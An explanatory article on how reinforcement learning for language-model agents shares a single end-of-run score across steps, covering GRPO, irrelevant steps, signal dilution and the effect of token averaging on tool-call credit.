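# Credit assignment in long agent runs that are scored only at the end

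## How one outcome is shared over the steps of a run

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each of the system's actions contributed to the result. There is little to decide when every action gets its own score, but often a long series of actions gets only one score, at the end, which doesn't show which actions earned it.

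Agents built on language models now learn from scores given only at the end of a run. The agent sends a command to a tool, such as a terminal or a search engine, reads the output and chooses the next command, until it submits a result. If the task is to fix a software bug, the trainer then runs the project's tests and records 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The training procedure must use that one number to determine whether to make each command the agent sent more or less likely in future runs.

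Marvin Minsky raised the credit assignment problem in 1961. As *Stop Summation* (2025) recounts, he asked how a success should be shared out over the many decisions that led to it. In agent runs, those decisions are now spread over 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. A turn is one message from the model and the reply it gets from its tools. A run often contains 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and sometimes more. By comparison, a model answering a mathematics question takes a single turn of perhaps 500 to 30,000 tokens.

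Coding agents fall well within that range. *TurnCost* (2026) sampled 600 published runs and found typical lengths of 60, 71, 97 and 134 turns for four pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and executes its commands. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) measured medians of about 40 turns for one 30-billion-parameter model and a little over 70 for a much larger one. Training runs can be shorter, because each task needs several and every run costs money. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) limits runs to 60 turns during training and 150 when testing the finished agent. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the run is.

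### The parts of a run

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task, from the prompt through all actions and observations to the end. "Run" and "rollout" mean the same thing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, write it as

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. A *turn*, or *step*, is one complete output of the model, usually some reasoning that ends in a tool call, together with the observation that follows.

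The model writes each turn one token at a time, so a run can be described in tokens or in turns. In the token view, each token is an action, and the situation after it is the old text plus that token. In the turn view, each whole turn is an action, and what comes next depends on the outside world, such as what a command does or what an unopened file contains. Zhang uses the token view for single-answer reasoning and the turn view for agents. The choice doesn't affect the training rule derived below. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs, and any credit given to a turn passes unchanged to each of its tokens. The record also includes tool output, but trainers leave it out of the update because the agent did not choose it.

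The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. The state $s_t$ is everything in the record up to step $t$. An *outcome reward* is a single score given to the whole trajectory at its end. The *return* is the sum of all rewards in the trajectory. When the outcome reward is the only reward, it equals the return, so $R$ can stand for both.

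Training on outcome rewards alone is called *outcome supervision*. *Process supervision* also scores the steps themselves, such as by checking that a tool call ran without error or by using a process reward model, which rates single steps instead of the finished trajectory. Outcome supervision is appealing because it has few requirements. Li and colleagues point out that a set of tasks and a reliable way to check the results are enough, without expert trajectories to imitate. Process supervision requires a way to judge unfinished work, and judging whether opening a certain file was a sound move is much harder than running a test suite. Zhang counts process reward models among the methods of credit assignment, since a model that scores steps in effect divides the outcome among them.

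Three more quantities are needed to state what good credit would be. The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the average return the agent gets from that state onward if it keeps to its current policy. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the average return if it first takes action $a$ and then keeps to its policy. The difference is the *advantage*,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

or how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. A step is *irrelevant* if the choice made there does not change the distribution of outcomes, and its advantage is then zero. *Credit*, finally, means the number by which a method scales the update to the probability of one step. Ideally the credit of a step would be its advantage. Nobody observes advantages, however, so each method has to estimate them or do without.

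### From a score to an update

The usual training rule is the policy gradient, and a few lines of algebra produce it. The trainer wants to raise the average return,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau),$$

where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent produces trajectory $\tau$. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest. Changing the parameters changes how likely each trajectory is and leaves its score alone, so

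$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau \nabla P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

This sum runs over every trajectory the agent could possibly produce, which is hopeless to compute. But $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and this substitution turns the sum into an average:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

To estimate an average, a sample of runs will do.

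One thing remains, which is to get from whole trajectories to steps. The probability of a trajectory is a long product. Some factors are the policy's probabilities for its actions and the others are the environment's probabilities for its responses. The logarithm makes the product a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. What is left is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

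The REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, computes for each step of a run the parameter change that would have made its action more likely, multiplies each change by the run's return, and adds up the results. When the only reward comes at the end, equal credit for every step follows from the algebra and isn't a separate design choice.

With rewards of 0 and 1 the rule has an awkward feature: a failed run has a return of zero and so changes nothing. The cure is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the return, so that a run counts as good or bad by comparison with what the trainer could have expected. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, go through the proof that this does no harm on average. For any state,

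$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount, and a constant multiplier cannot favour any action. The baseline can also vary from state to state, as long as it does not depend on the action being judged. The natural choice is the value $V(s_t)$, which makes each step's credit an estimate of that step's advantage. This requires the value of every state in the run, and estimating those values takes a critic, a second model trained to predict the return. A later section covers critics.

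### Four attempts at one repair

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The trainer has the agent attempt the same task $G$ times and compares each run with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $i$ is the run number, $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards, and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from that mean. Most versions add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The formula contains no $t$, so every turn of run $i$, and every token the model wrote in it, gets the same $A_i$. This makes it a case of *trajectory-level credit*.

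In an example that later sections also use, an agent has to fix a bug in a program. In every run it begins by listing the directory and reading the failing test. It may then print the working directory, which shows the folder it is in but has no bearing on the repair. After that, it picks a source file and edits it. The tests pass if it picks the one file that contains the bug, and fail otherwise.

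| Run | Lists the directory, reads the failing test | Prints the working directory | File picked | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | right | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | yes | no | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | yes | yes | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | yes | no | right | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the two successes and −1 for the two failures. In run 1, the command that prints the working directory therefore gets as much credit as the choice of the right file.

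The size of these numbers varies because papers compute them differently. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains agents on software repair, computes the standard deviation as above. *Li²SAO* (2026) divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ inside the square root, which shrinks the advantages to about ±0.87. Zhang and Mishra and colleagues write GRPO without the standard deviation, which leaves ±0.5. A close relative of GRPO compares each run with the mean of only the *other* runs, which gives ±0.67 here. In every version, all steps of a run get the same number.

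The trainer gives each choice the score of its run, then adds up the four runs. Choosing the right file gets +1 twice, in runs 1 and 4, and choosing the wrong file gets −1 twice. Printing the working directory gets +1 in run 1 and −1 in run 3, and not printing it gets −1 in run 2 and +1 in run 4, so both add up to zero. All four runs have the same history when the agent either prints or doesn't, so the parameter changes for that choice cancel exactly. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the right file and doesn't change how likely it is to print the directory.

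The first two steps also get zero net credit (+1 −1 −1 +1), though for a different reason. Reading the failing test may well be necessary for the repair, but every run did it, so there is no run without it to compare against. No method that uses only these four scores could determine whether it helped.

The cancellation is this neat because the four runs happen to contain every combination once. With only runs 1 and 2, printing would have received the same positive credit as the right file. The next section covers this kind of noise from irrelevant steps.

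### Why the crude rule can learn

The result that holds exactly in the four runs holds on average over a large number of runs. Suppose the agent picks the right file half the time, and its return is always 1 after the right file and 0 after the wrong one. The value of its position before the choice is then 0.5, so the advantage of picking the right file is +0.5 and the advantage of picking the wrong one is −0.5. After printing the working directory the agent still succeeds half the time, so the advantage of printing is zero. If we subtract the baseline of 0.5 from each return, the average over all the runs in which the agent printed is zero, and the average over all the runs in which it picked the right file is +0.5. The average credit of each step over many runs therefore equals its advantage, even though all the steps within a single run get the same credit.

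When the only reward comes at the end, a run's return is one random draw from the returns that can follow any given step, so it is a noisy but fair sample of $Q(s_t, a_t)$ for every $t$. The baseline contributes nothing on average, so the gradient estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many samples is the true gradient. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, prove the part of this that concerns irrelevant steps for GRPO's own advantage, which includes division by the standard deviation. If every action the policy might take in a state leads to the same distribution of returns, that state adds nothing to the expected update. The proof requires equal distributions, not just equal averages, because dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear. With a pass-or-fail reward, equal averages imply equal distributions, because the success rate determines the whole distribution.

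In practice, GRPO differs from the plain form in several ways. The group mean includes the run being judged, which multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, or three quarters for four runs, without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for one task with a pass-or-fail reward, and groups that contain at least one success and one failure, the expected GRPO update is the true gradient times a factor that depends on the agent's success rate. The update therefore has the right direction for that task, but tasks are weighted differently than in a plain average. If one run in eight succeeds, the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The proof leaves out the correction that trainers apply when the runs come from an older version of the policy, and that correction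 introduces some bias. Averaging over runs of unequal length, such as the 14-turn success and 50-turn failure on one task in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), can also introduce bias, which is discussed in its own section below.

Some criticisms of GRPO are stronger in their wording than the mathematics allows. *Every Step Counts* (2026), on agents that write database queries, proves that GRPO raises the probability of a useless step when that step occurs in a successful run. So it does, as run 1 shows. But the same step also occurs in failed runs, where GRPO lowers it, and if the step truly has no influence the two balance in the long run. (A step that wastes time the agent needed is a different case, since it does lower the success rate, and the average credit then reflects that.)

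Mishra and colleagues go further and describe GRPO as inherently a single-turn method, because it subtracts the same estimate, the value of the starting state, at every step. The advantage at a later step should instead use the value of the state the agent has reached by then. They call the discrepancy a bias that grows along the run, especially when rewards also arrive along the way. The discrepancy is an error in the advantage of the individual step, but it depends only on what happened before the action, so in the plain policy gradient it averages out like any other baseline. It still makes the update noisier, and in a long run the added noise can be large.

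Because each run is compared with the others in its group, the advantages in a group always sum to zero, as Mishra and colleagues note. If all runs succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the task drops out of the update, so the agent learns only from tasks it sometimes solves.

### What trainers do in 2026

GRPO was made for single answers but is now widely used to train agents. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls it the predominant algorithm in recent research on training agents. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which aims to improve on GRPO, describes it as a common foundation of the field. These descriptions don't measure how many companies use it, and the largest companies seldom publish their training methods.

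*K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report by the K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. For the largest, the team trained separate experts in five areas, including search, tool use and office work, and then merged them. The team used a variant of GRPO on full multi-turn trajectories. The algorithm takes each run's final score, subtracts the mean for the group of attempts at the same task, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token the model wrote in that run. The agent attempted each search or office task 32 times and each tool-use task 128 times, with a context limit of 96,000 to 128,000 tokens.

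Much of the skill is in deciding which runs to compare. If a server crashes during a run, the team discards the whole group. Scoring the crashed run 0 would penalize the agent for a failure it did not cause, and dropping only that run would skew the baseline, because crashes are more common in long runs with many tool calls. The agent is responsible for hitting the token limit, so the score of a run that does so still counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation, but the run itself produces no update. The team also discards groups whose scores are all equal, whereas *CUA-SWE* (2026) keeps them with an advantage of zero.

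*K2-Horizon* scores tool use and office work on a continuous scale rather than as 0 or 1, and it penalizes malformed or repeated tool calls. Although a single identifiable step causes each penalty, the penalty is included in the score of the whole trajectory, so every other step in the run shares it.

Smaller-scale academic work is similar. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) proposes an alternative to reinforcement learning and uses GRPO as the baseline. Its GRPO setup uses eight runs per software task and assigns the same advantage to all the reasoning and tool calls in a run.

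It is now well documented that agents can learn from outcomes alone. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents before and after training by pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. Two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on outcomes alone, kept their lead over the untrained models as $K$ grew, as did two models from other families. This is evidence against the old suspicion that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do with enough tries. Models trained by two methods with finer credit also kept their lead, so the result is evidence that outcome-only training works, but doesn't show that it works as well as the alternatives. The *K2-Horizon* model ranks first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks among the open models its makers compared it with,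 but the rankings don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the training before and after it.

Other studies have found problems with whole-run credit. Zhang cites work from 2024 in which a standard method with one reward per run failed to learn an effective policy over several turns, and work from 2025 in which agents trained on whole-run credit began repeating themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that in both training and evaluation, the more steps a task requires, the less can be learned about them from a single verdict at the end. Researchers have responded by proposing many ways to divide the outcome more finely. Zhang's survey, which runs from January 2024 to the end of July 2026, includes 56 of them.

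## What irrelevant steps do when every step shares the outcome

*Every Step Counts* proves that GRPO reinforces a useless step in a successful run, and Pernot and Retault prove that an irrelevant step adds nothing to the expected update. These results are consistent because the first is about a single run, while the expected update is an average over all the runs the agent could have produced. The update from any one batch of runs differs from that average, and the difference grows with the number of irrelevant steps.

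### Two definitions of a step that doesn't matter

*Every Step Counts* calls a step $a_k$ useless if deleting it from a finished run would leave the outcome unchanged:

$$R(\tau) = R(\tau \setminus a_k).$$

Its examples are a database query that runs without error but is irrelevant to the final answer, and a query that fetches information the agent already has.

Pernot and Retault compare alternatives instead of deleting anything. They call a state *routine* if any step the agent takes there is irrelevant in the sense defined earlier:

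$$P(R \mid s, a) = P(R \mid s, a') \quad \text{for all actions } a, a' \text{ that the policy might take in } s.$$

All other states are *critical*.

These definitions can disagree. Suppose a coding agent has decided to look at the test failures. It can run the full test suite, run only the failing test, or open a saved log, and its chance of repairing the bug is about the same in each case. The step is therefore irrelevant, but it isn't useless, because the agent needs the information and deleting the step could ruin the run. The first two steps of the repair example are an extreme case, because every run takes them and so both states count as routine.

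Taken literally, the definition fits hardly any state, because a language model gives some probability to every possible command, including one that deletes the repository. Pernot and Retault accept this, treat exact equality as an idealization, and expect their results to hold approximately when the alternatives are nearly equivalent.

*Decision density* is the expected number of critical states in a run, $\bar C$, divided by the number of turns, $T$:

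$$\rho = \bar C / T.$$

If a run consists of listing the directory, reading the test, running one harmless command and picking a file, only one of the four steps affects the outcome, so the density of relevant steps is 0.25. Adding 46 more harmless commands would lower it to 0.02.

### Why the expected update is zero

The proof concerns one run $i$ in a group of $G$ and one routine state $s$ that the run reaches at step $t$. That step contributes $A_i u_t$ to the update, where $A_i$ is the run's advantage and $u_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s)$ is the parameter change that would make the chosen action more likely. The proof shows that $A_i u_t$ is zero on average.

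The trainer samples the runs independently, so the other returns in the group carry no information about run $i$, and we can hold the other runs fixed. The advantage $A_i$ depends only on the group's returns, so its only remaining unknown is $R_i$.

Now let $m_a$ be the average advantage of run $i$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$m_a = \mathbb{E}[A_i \mid s, a, \text{other runs}].$$

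In a routine state, $R_i$ has the same distribution after every action. Any function of $R_i$ then has the same average whichever action is taken, so $m_a$ equals some constant $c$ for every $a$.

The last step is to average over the actions the agent might take:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i u_t \mid s, \text{other runs}] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, m_a = c \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

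The second equality replaces $m_a$ with $c$, and the sum is then zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias to the gradient estimate. (The proof also assumes that a small change in the parameters doesn't add or remove possible actions.) The sum is zero whatever the returns of the other runs, so it is also zero on average over them.

The constant $c$ need not be zero, and this resolves most of the apparent contradiction. Suppose the agent has a chance to print the working directory *after* it has picked the right file. Success is then certain, so in any group with some failures, every run that gets this far has a positive advantage. It looks as if GRPO must make printing more and more common. But runs that don't print at this point get the same positive advantage, and the agent cannot do more of both. If it prints with probability $p$, a run that prints raises the log-odds of printing,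 $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by an amount proportional to $1-p$. A run that doesn't print lowers them by an amount proportional to $p$. The average is

$$p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0.$$

The proposition in *Every Step Counts* is about the step's credit, which is positive in all of these runs. But whether printing becomes more likely depends on how its credit compares with the alternative's.

### Lucky and unlucky groups

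In the four runs of the repair example, printing the working directory received credit of +1 in run 1 and −1 in run 3, which cancelled. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the total push on the log-odds of printing is the sum of the advantages of the runs that printed.

Suppose instead that both successful runs had printed and neither failed run had. Printing would then have received +2, the same as picking the right file. Nothing in that group would show that choosing the file mattered and printing didn't.

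We can calculate how often this happens. If the agent prints half the time, regardless of which file it will pick, there are 16 equally likely patterns of printing across two successes and two failures.

| Total credit for printing | Patterns out of 16 |
|---|---|
| +2 | 1 |
| +1 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 |
| −1 | 4 |
| −2 | 1 |

The credit for printing averages zero across the 16 patterns, but it is exactly zero in only six of them. Picking the right file earns +2 in all 16. Over many groups, the agent learns to pick the right file, while its tendency to print drifts up and down at random.

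If GRPO systematically favoured useless steps, agents trained with it would accumulate them. *Every Step Counts* gives some relevant figures in a comparison of running costs. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO made 1.09 tool calls per question, slightly fewer than the 1.22 made by the same model trained with FineStep, the step-level method the paper proposes. With eight attempts per question, the totals were 8.71 and 9.73. An agent trained with GSPO, another algorithm that gives a whole run one advantage, made 3.66 calls per question and 29.27 over eight attempts. Sharing the outcome can't fully explain these extra calls, because GRPO shares it too. The counts don't measure the quality of the calls, and the GRPO agents had the worst record for invalid, repeated and uninformative queries.

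FineStep gives each query its own reward. An invalid or repeated query gets 0, and any other query gets 1 plus the fraction of the correct answer's cells that appear in its result. It standardizes these rewards and mixes them in equal parts with an advantage based on the outcome. A useless step in a successful run therefore becomes less likely only if its own score is far enough below average to outweigh the credit from the success.

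Averaged over several database benchmarks, FineStep beat GRPO by 3.25 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2.00 with an 8-billion one and 1.60 with a 30-billion one. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra information in the step rewards. On BIRD, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 68.51% with the full method, 66.23% with GRPO, and 65.97% with a version of FineStep that dropped the step rewards but still varied outcome credit by step. The step rewards depend on comparing each query's result with the correct answer, which few tasks allow. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest where that comparison isn't possible, a simplified FineStep scored 34.6% and GRPO 33.3%.

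### The cost of cancelling only on average

Pernot and Retault measure the cost by a signal-to-noise ratio. For a single parameter of the model, this is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of the update from one sample to the next:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[g]|}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[g]}}.$$

Adding irrelevant steps while the number of critical steps stays fixed does not change the size of the average update, because irrelevant steps contribute nothing to it. The effect on the variance depends on how credit is assigned.

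With step-level credit from a perfect critic, an irrelevant step has an advantage of exactly zero in every run. It adds no variance. With trajectory-level credit, the same step gets the whole run's advantage, which is zero only on average. In the table above, the credit for printing has a variance of 1. Ten independent choices of that kind would have a total variance of 10, and a hundred would have 100. For long runs the variance therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and the standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. With $\bar C$ fixed, $T = \bar C/\rho$, which gives

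$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{step}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{trajectory}}} \propto \sqrt{T} \propto \rho^{-1/2}.$$

Pernot and Retault call this effect *signal dilution*. If decision density $\rho$ falls from one step in two to one in fifty, the advantage of step-level credit grows fivefold. A trainer who keeps trajectory-level credit can make up for dilution with a larger batch, because averaging over more runs reduces the variance, but the batch has to grow in proportion to $1/\rho$.

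By this account, the problem is the number of irrelevant steps, and length matters only because longer runs tend to have more of them. A run of 100 turns has no dilution if every turn matters. Pernot and Retault conclude that a critic is unlikely to be worth using on tasks where every turn matters, however long they are.

The noise does harm because the steps share parameters. A language model uses the same weights for printing and for picking files, so random updates from one also affect the other. The theorem accounts for this by assuming that the contributions of irrelevant steps accumulate at the parameter in question.

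That assumption also requires the agent to keep choosing at random on irrelevant steps. For a choice between two actions, the variance of $u_t$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the agent prints half the time but only about 0.01 when it prints 99% of the time. An agent with fixed habits therefore produces little noise. Training tends to make agents more predictable, so dilution should be worst early on. However, if random drift leaves the agent with a pointless habit, that habit may persist because later updates to it will be small.

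The perfect critic is the least realistic assumption. A real critic makes errors, and they bring back noise at the irrelevant steps. If the errors add variance $\sigma^2$ per turn to the update and average out to zero, the ratio becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}}.$$

Once $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $\rho$, lowering the density further no longer widens the gap. Step-level credit thus helps most when critical steps are rare, which is also when the critic must be most accurate. If the critic's errors don't average out, they can push the update in the wrong direction, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Imperfect critics, predictable agents and states that are only roughly routine all shrink the gap, so Pernot and Retault present $\rho^{-1/2}$ as an upper limit on the possible gain from finer credit.

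### A test with doors

To test the prediction, Pernot and Retault built an artificial task called Diluted Doors. The agent, a small transformer, passes through a series of rooms. Some rooms have one correct door, which is the same in every episode. These rooms are separated by $L$ others in which every path leads to an identical copy of what follows, so the choice there cannot affect the return. The decision density is exactly $1/(1+L)$. Changing $L$ adds or removes irrelevant steps without altering the real decisions.

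The first experiment compared the two kinds of credit on the same batches before any training, when the value of every state could be calculated exactly. With no irrelevant rooms, the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.30 times higher for step-level credit. With 50 irrelevant rooms for each real decision, it was 17.41 times higher. The fitted exponent was −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5.

The second experiment measured how many training steps the agent took to reach an average reward of 0.9. The step-level version estimated the value of each state by playing out several continuations from it. With no irrelevant rooms, the step-level and trajectory-level versions needed about the same number of training steps. With 50 irrelevant rooms per decision, the trajectory-level version needed 2.1 times as many (95% interval 1.8 to 2.5).

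A 17-fold advantage in signal quality at the start thus became a twofold advantage in training steps. The second experiment's imperfect estimates may explain part of the difference. The comparison also leaves out the extra continuations, which would use a lot of resources for an agent that runs test suites or searches the web. Pernot and Retault did not test language-model agents, so the size of the effect for such agents is unknown.

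### When every step has to be right

Long runs can be hard to learn from even if they contain no irrelevant steps. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, analysed chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next and only the final answer gets a score. If step $j$ goes right with probability $q_j$, given that everything before it did, the whole chain of $h$ steps succeeds with probability

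$$s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h.$$

They prove that, with $N$ runs in a batch and a low success rate, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $N s_h$. (Their ratio is the square of the one Pernot and Retault use.) This is because successful runs carry nearly all the information, and a long chain produces very few of them. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about once in 9 attempts, and a chain of 50 about once in 70,000. To keep the ratio constant, the batch has to grow by the same factor as the success rate falls.

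Dilution by irrelevant steps increases the number of runs needed roughly in proportion to the number of those steps, so 50 of them per decision would require something like 50 times as many runs. This is mild compared with the effect of necessary steps, which increase the number of runs needed exponentially.

Motwani and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of grade-school word problems. Before training, it solved 82.79% of single problems and 3.57% of chains of five. Training only on chains of five, with a score only for the final answer, lowered the success rate on those chains to 1.49%. A curriculum that began with single problems and worked up to chains of five raised it to 9.82% with the same amount of computation.

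Dividing the outcome more finely wouldn't have solved this problem, because when every run in a group fails, there is no success to divide. Motwani and colleagues show that rewarding each correct step would help as much as the curriculum, since with either method the required batch size grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. But someone has to supply the new information about the steps that these rewards provide. Their model is also less forgiving than most agent tasks, since a single mistake ruins the chain. A coding agent that opens the wrong file can often go back and open another.

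### How a necessary step can become less likely

*PORTool* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a GRPO-style update can make a step less likely on average, even if no run succeeds without that step.

Let $p$ be the probability that the step appears in a run, and $q$ the probability of success when it does. The theorem also involves the lengths of the runs. The version of GRPO that Wu and colleagues analyse divides each run's contribution by the number of tokens in it, so each token counts for more in a short run than in a long one. Let $L_c$ be the average of 1/length for successful runs, $L_w$ the same average for failed runs that contain the step, and $L_0$ the average for runs without it. For a small enough update, the step becomes less likely if

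$$(1 - pq)\,L_c < p\,\big[(1-q)\,L_w - L_0\big].$$

The proof compares the average length-weighted credit of runs that contain the step with that of runs that don't. The step loses probability if the first average is lower. When all runs have the same length, the three $L$ terms cancel and the condition becomes $1 - pq < -pq$, or $1 < 0$, which is never true. The expected update therefore always favours a necessary step when lengths are equal, as one would hope, since runs without the step always fail and runs with it sometimes succeed.

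This is violated only if failed runs that contain the step are much shorter than the other runs. Suppose the agent reads the failing test in 90% of runs and succeeds in half of those, and that successful runs and runs without the step are all 10,000 tokens long. The violation then occurs if the failures that include reading the test are shorter than about 3,100 tokens, as when the agent reads the test and quickly gives up. Each token in those short failures gets more than three times the weight of a token in a successful repair, and the penalty for reading the test outweighs the reward.

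None of this conflicts with the zero-average result, which Pernot and Retault prove only for irrelevant steps whose credit depends on the returns alone. A necessary step is not irrelevant, and dividing by length makes credit depend on length as well as the returns. The next section shows how this division can stop the credit for irrelevant steps from cancelling.

An earlier version of the proof included only the runs that contained the step. Wu and colleagues corrected this by adding the runs without the step, because penalizing the alternatives to a step makes that step more likely.

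Wu and colleagues don't report how often their condition holds in practice. Their method, which compares alternative continuations from the same point, reached 52.0% accuracy on questions put to a virtual assistant, against 46.1% for GRPO. The two methods differ in several ways, so the gain isn't evidence that GRPO had been unlearning necessary steps.

### How many tool calls an agent could have skipped

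Decision density is hard to observe, but researchers have tried to count superfluous steps directly. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. The runs came from two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The paper found that 68.0% of tool calls were removable and that 82.8% of runs contained at least one removable call.

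Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, made these judgements by going through each run call by call. It marked a call as removable if the agent could have skipped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. In a second set of runs from the 9-billion-parameter model, it marked 61.0% of calls as removable.

To check the judge, Ye and colleagues used a fixed rule to find near-copies of earlier calls, with almost the same arguments and results. The rule flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls, and the judge had marked 99.8% of those as removable. This suggests that the judge handles repeated calls well, but they are the easiest kind to recognize. The check provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on other calls, such as a search in an unhelpful direction.

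It would be tempting to conclude that 68% of the steps were irrelevant and that decision density was at most 0.32. But removable calls can affect the outcome. In the 9-billion-parameter model's runs, 15.6% used up the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. Many had got stuck repeating a search. Each repeat was removable, yet choosing to search again instead of answering lowered the chance of success, so its advantage was negative. More generally, the 221 runs included 116 with repeated calls, and 68.1% of those gave a wrong answer. (Hard questions may cause both the repetition and the errors.)

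Whether a call is removable is also judged in hindsight, from the finished run. If a coding agent opens the wrong file and later finds the right one, the first call is removable, but a better choice at the time would have left more time for the repair. Conversely, an agent may have to run the tests in one way or another, so the call isn't removable, but which way it picks makes no difference. The share of removable calls is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of irrelevant steps.

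Many of the calls do seem to have been harmless. Ye and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model with a reward that penalizes tool calls. In the setting that led to fewer calls, the trained model made 3.42 calls per question, down from 8.26, and its success rate was 39.8%, compared with 40.2% before. More than half of the reduction came from runs that no longer hit the limit. But on the 37 questions that both models answered correctly every time, calls still fell by 57.5%.

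Removable calls were about equally common at both model sizes, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that they result more from the training objective than from any one model's lack of skill. The zero-average result supports this explanation. If a superfluous call has no effect on success, training on outcomes alone tends, on average, neither to remove it nor to add more. Removing such calls requires a penalty for making them, such as the one Ye and colleagues added. Measuring decision density itself would require a different kind of experiment, which Pernot and Retault suggest but did not run. In it, researchers would return an agent to the same state many times, have it take different actions there, and compare how often it then succeeds.

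## How trajectory length shifts credit against tool calls

GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, but a token's weight in the update also depends on how the trainer averages over tokens. Each token the model wrote contributes one term, which is its run's advantage times the parameter change that would make that token more likely. A batch contains thousands of these terms from runs of very different lengths. The averaging rule determines how much a long run counts compared with a short one, and it can shift credit against tool calls.

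### Two ways to average

*ARLArena* (2026), a study of how to keep agent training stable, lists four averaging rules and identifies two as the most common. *Token averaging* adds up the terms for all tokens and divides by their number, $N$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_t A_i u_{i,t}, \qquad N = \sum_i L_i.$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in run $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the parameter change for token $t$ of that run. *Trajectory averaging*, the original GRPO rule, averages within each run first and then across the $G$ runs:

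$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t A_i u_{i,t}.$$

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds after 200 tokens and another fails after 1,000. With token averaging, every token has a weight of 1/1,200, so the failed run gets five sixths of the total weight. With trajectory averaging, each run gets half, so each token has a weight of 1/400 in the successful run and 1/2,000 in the failed one.

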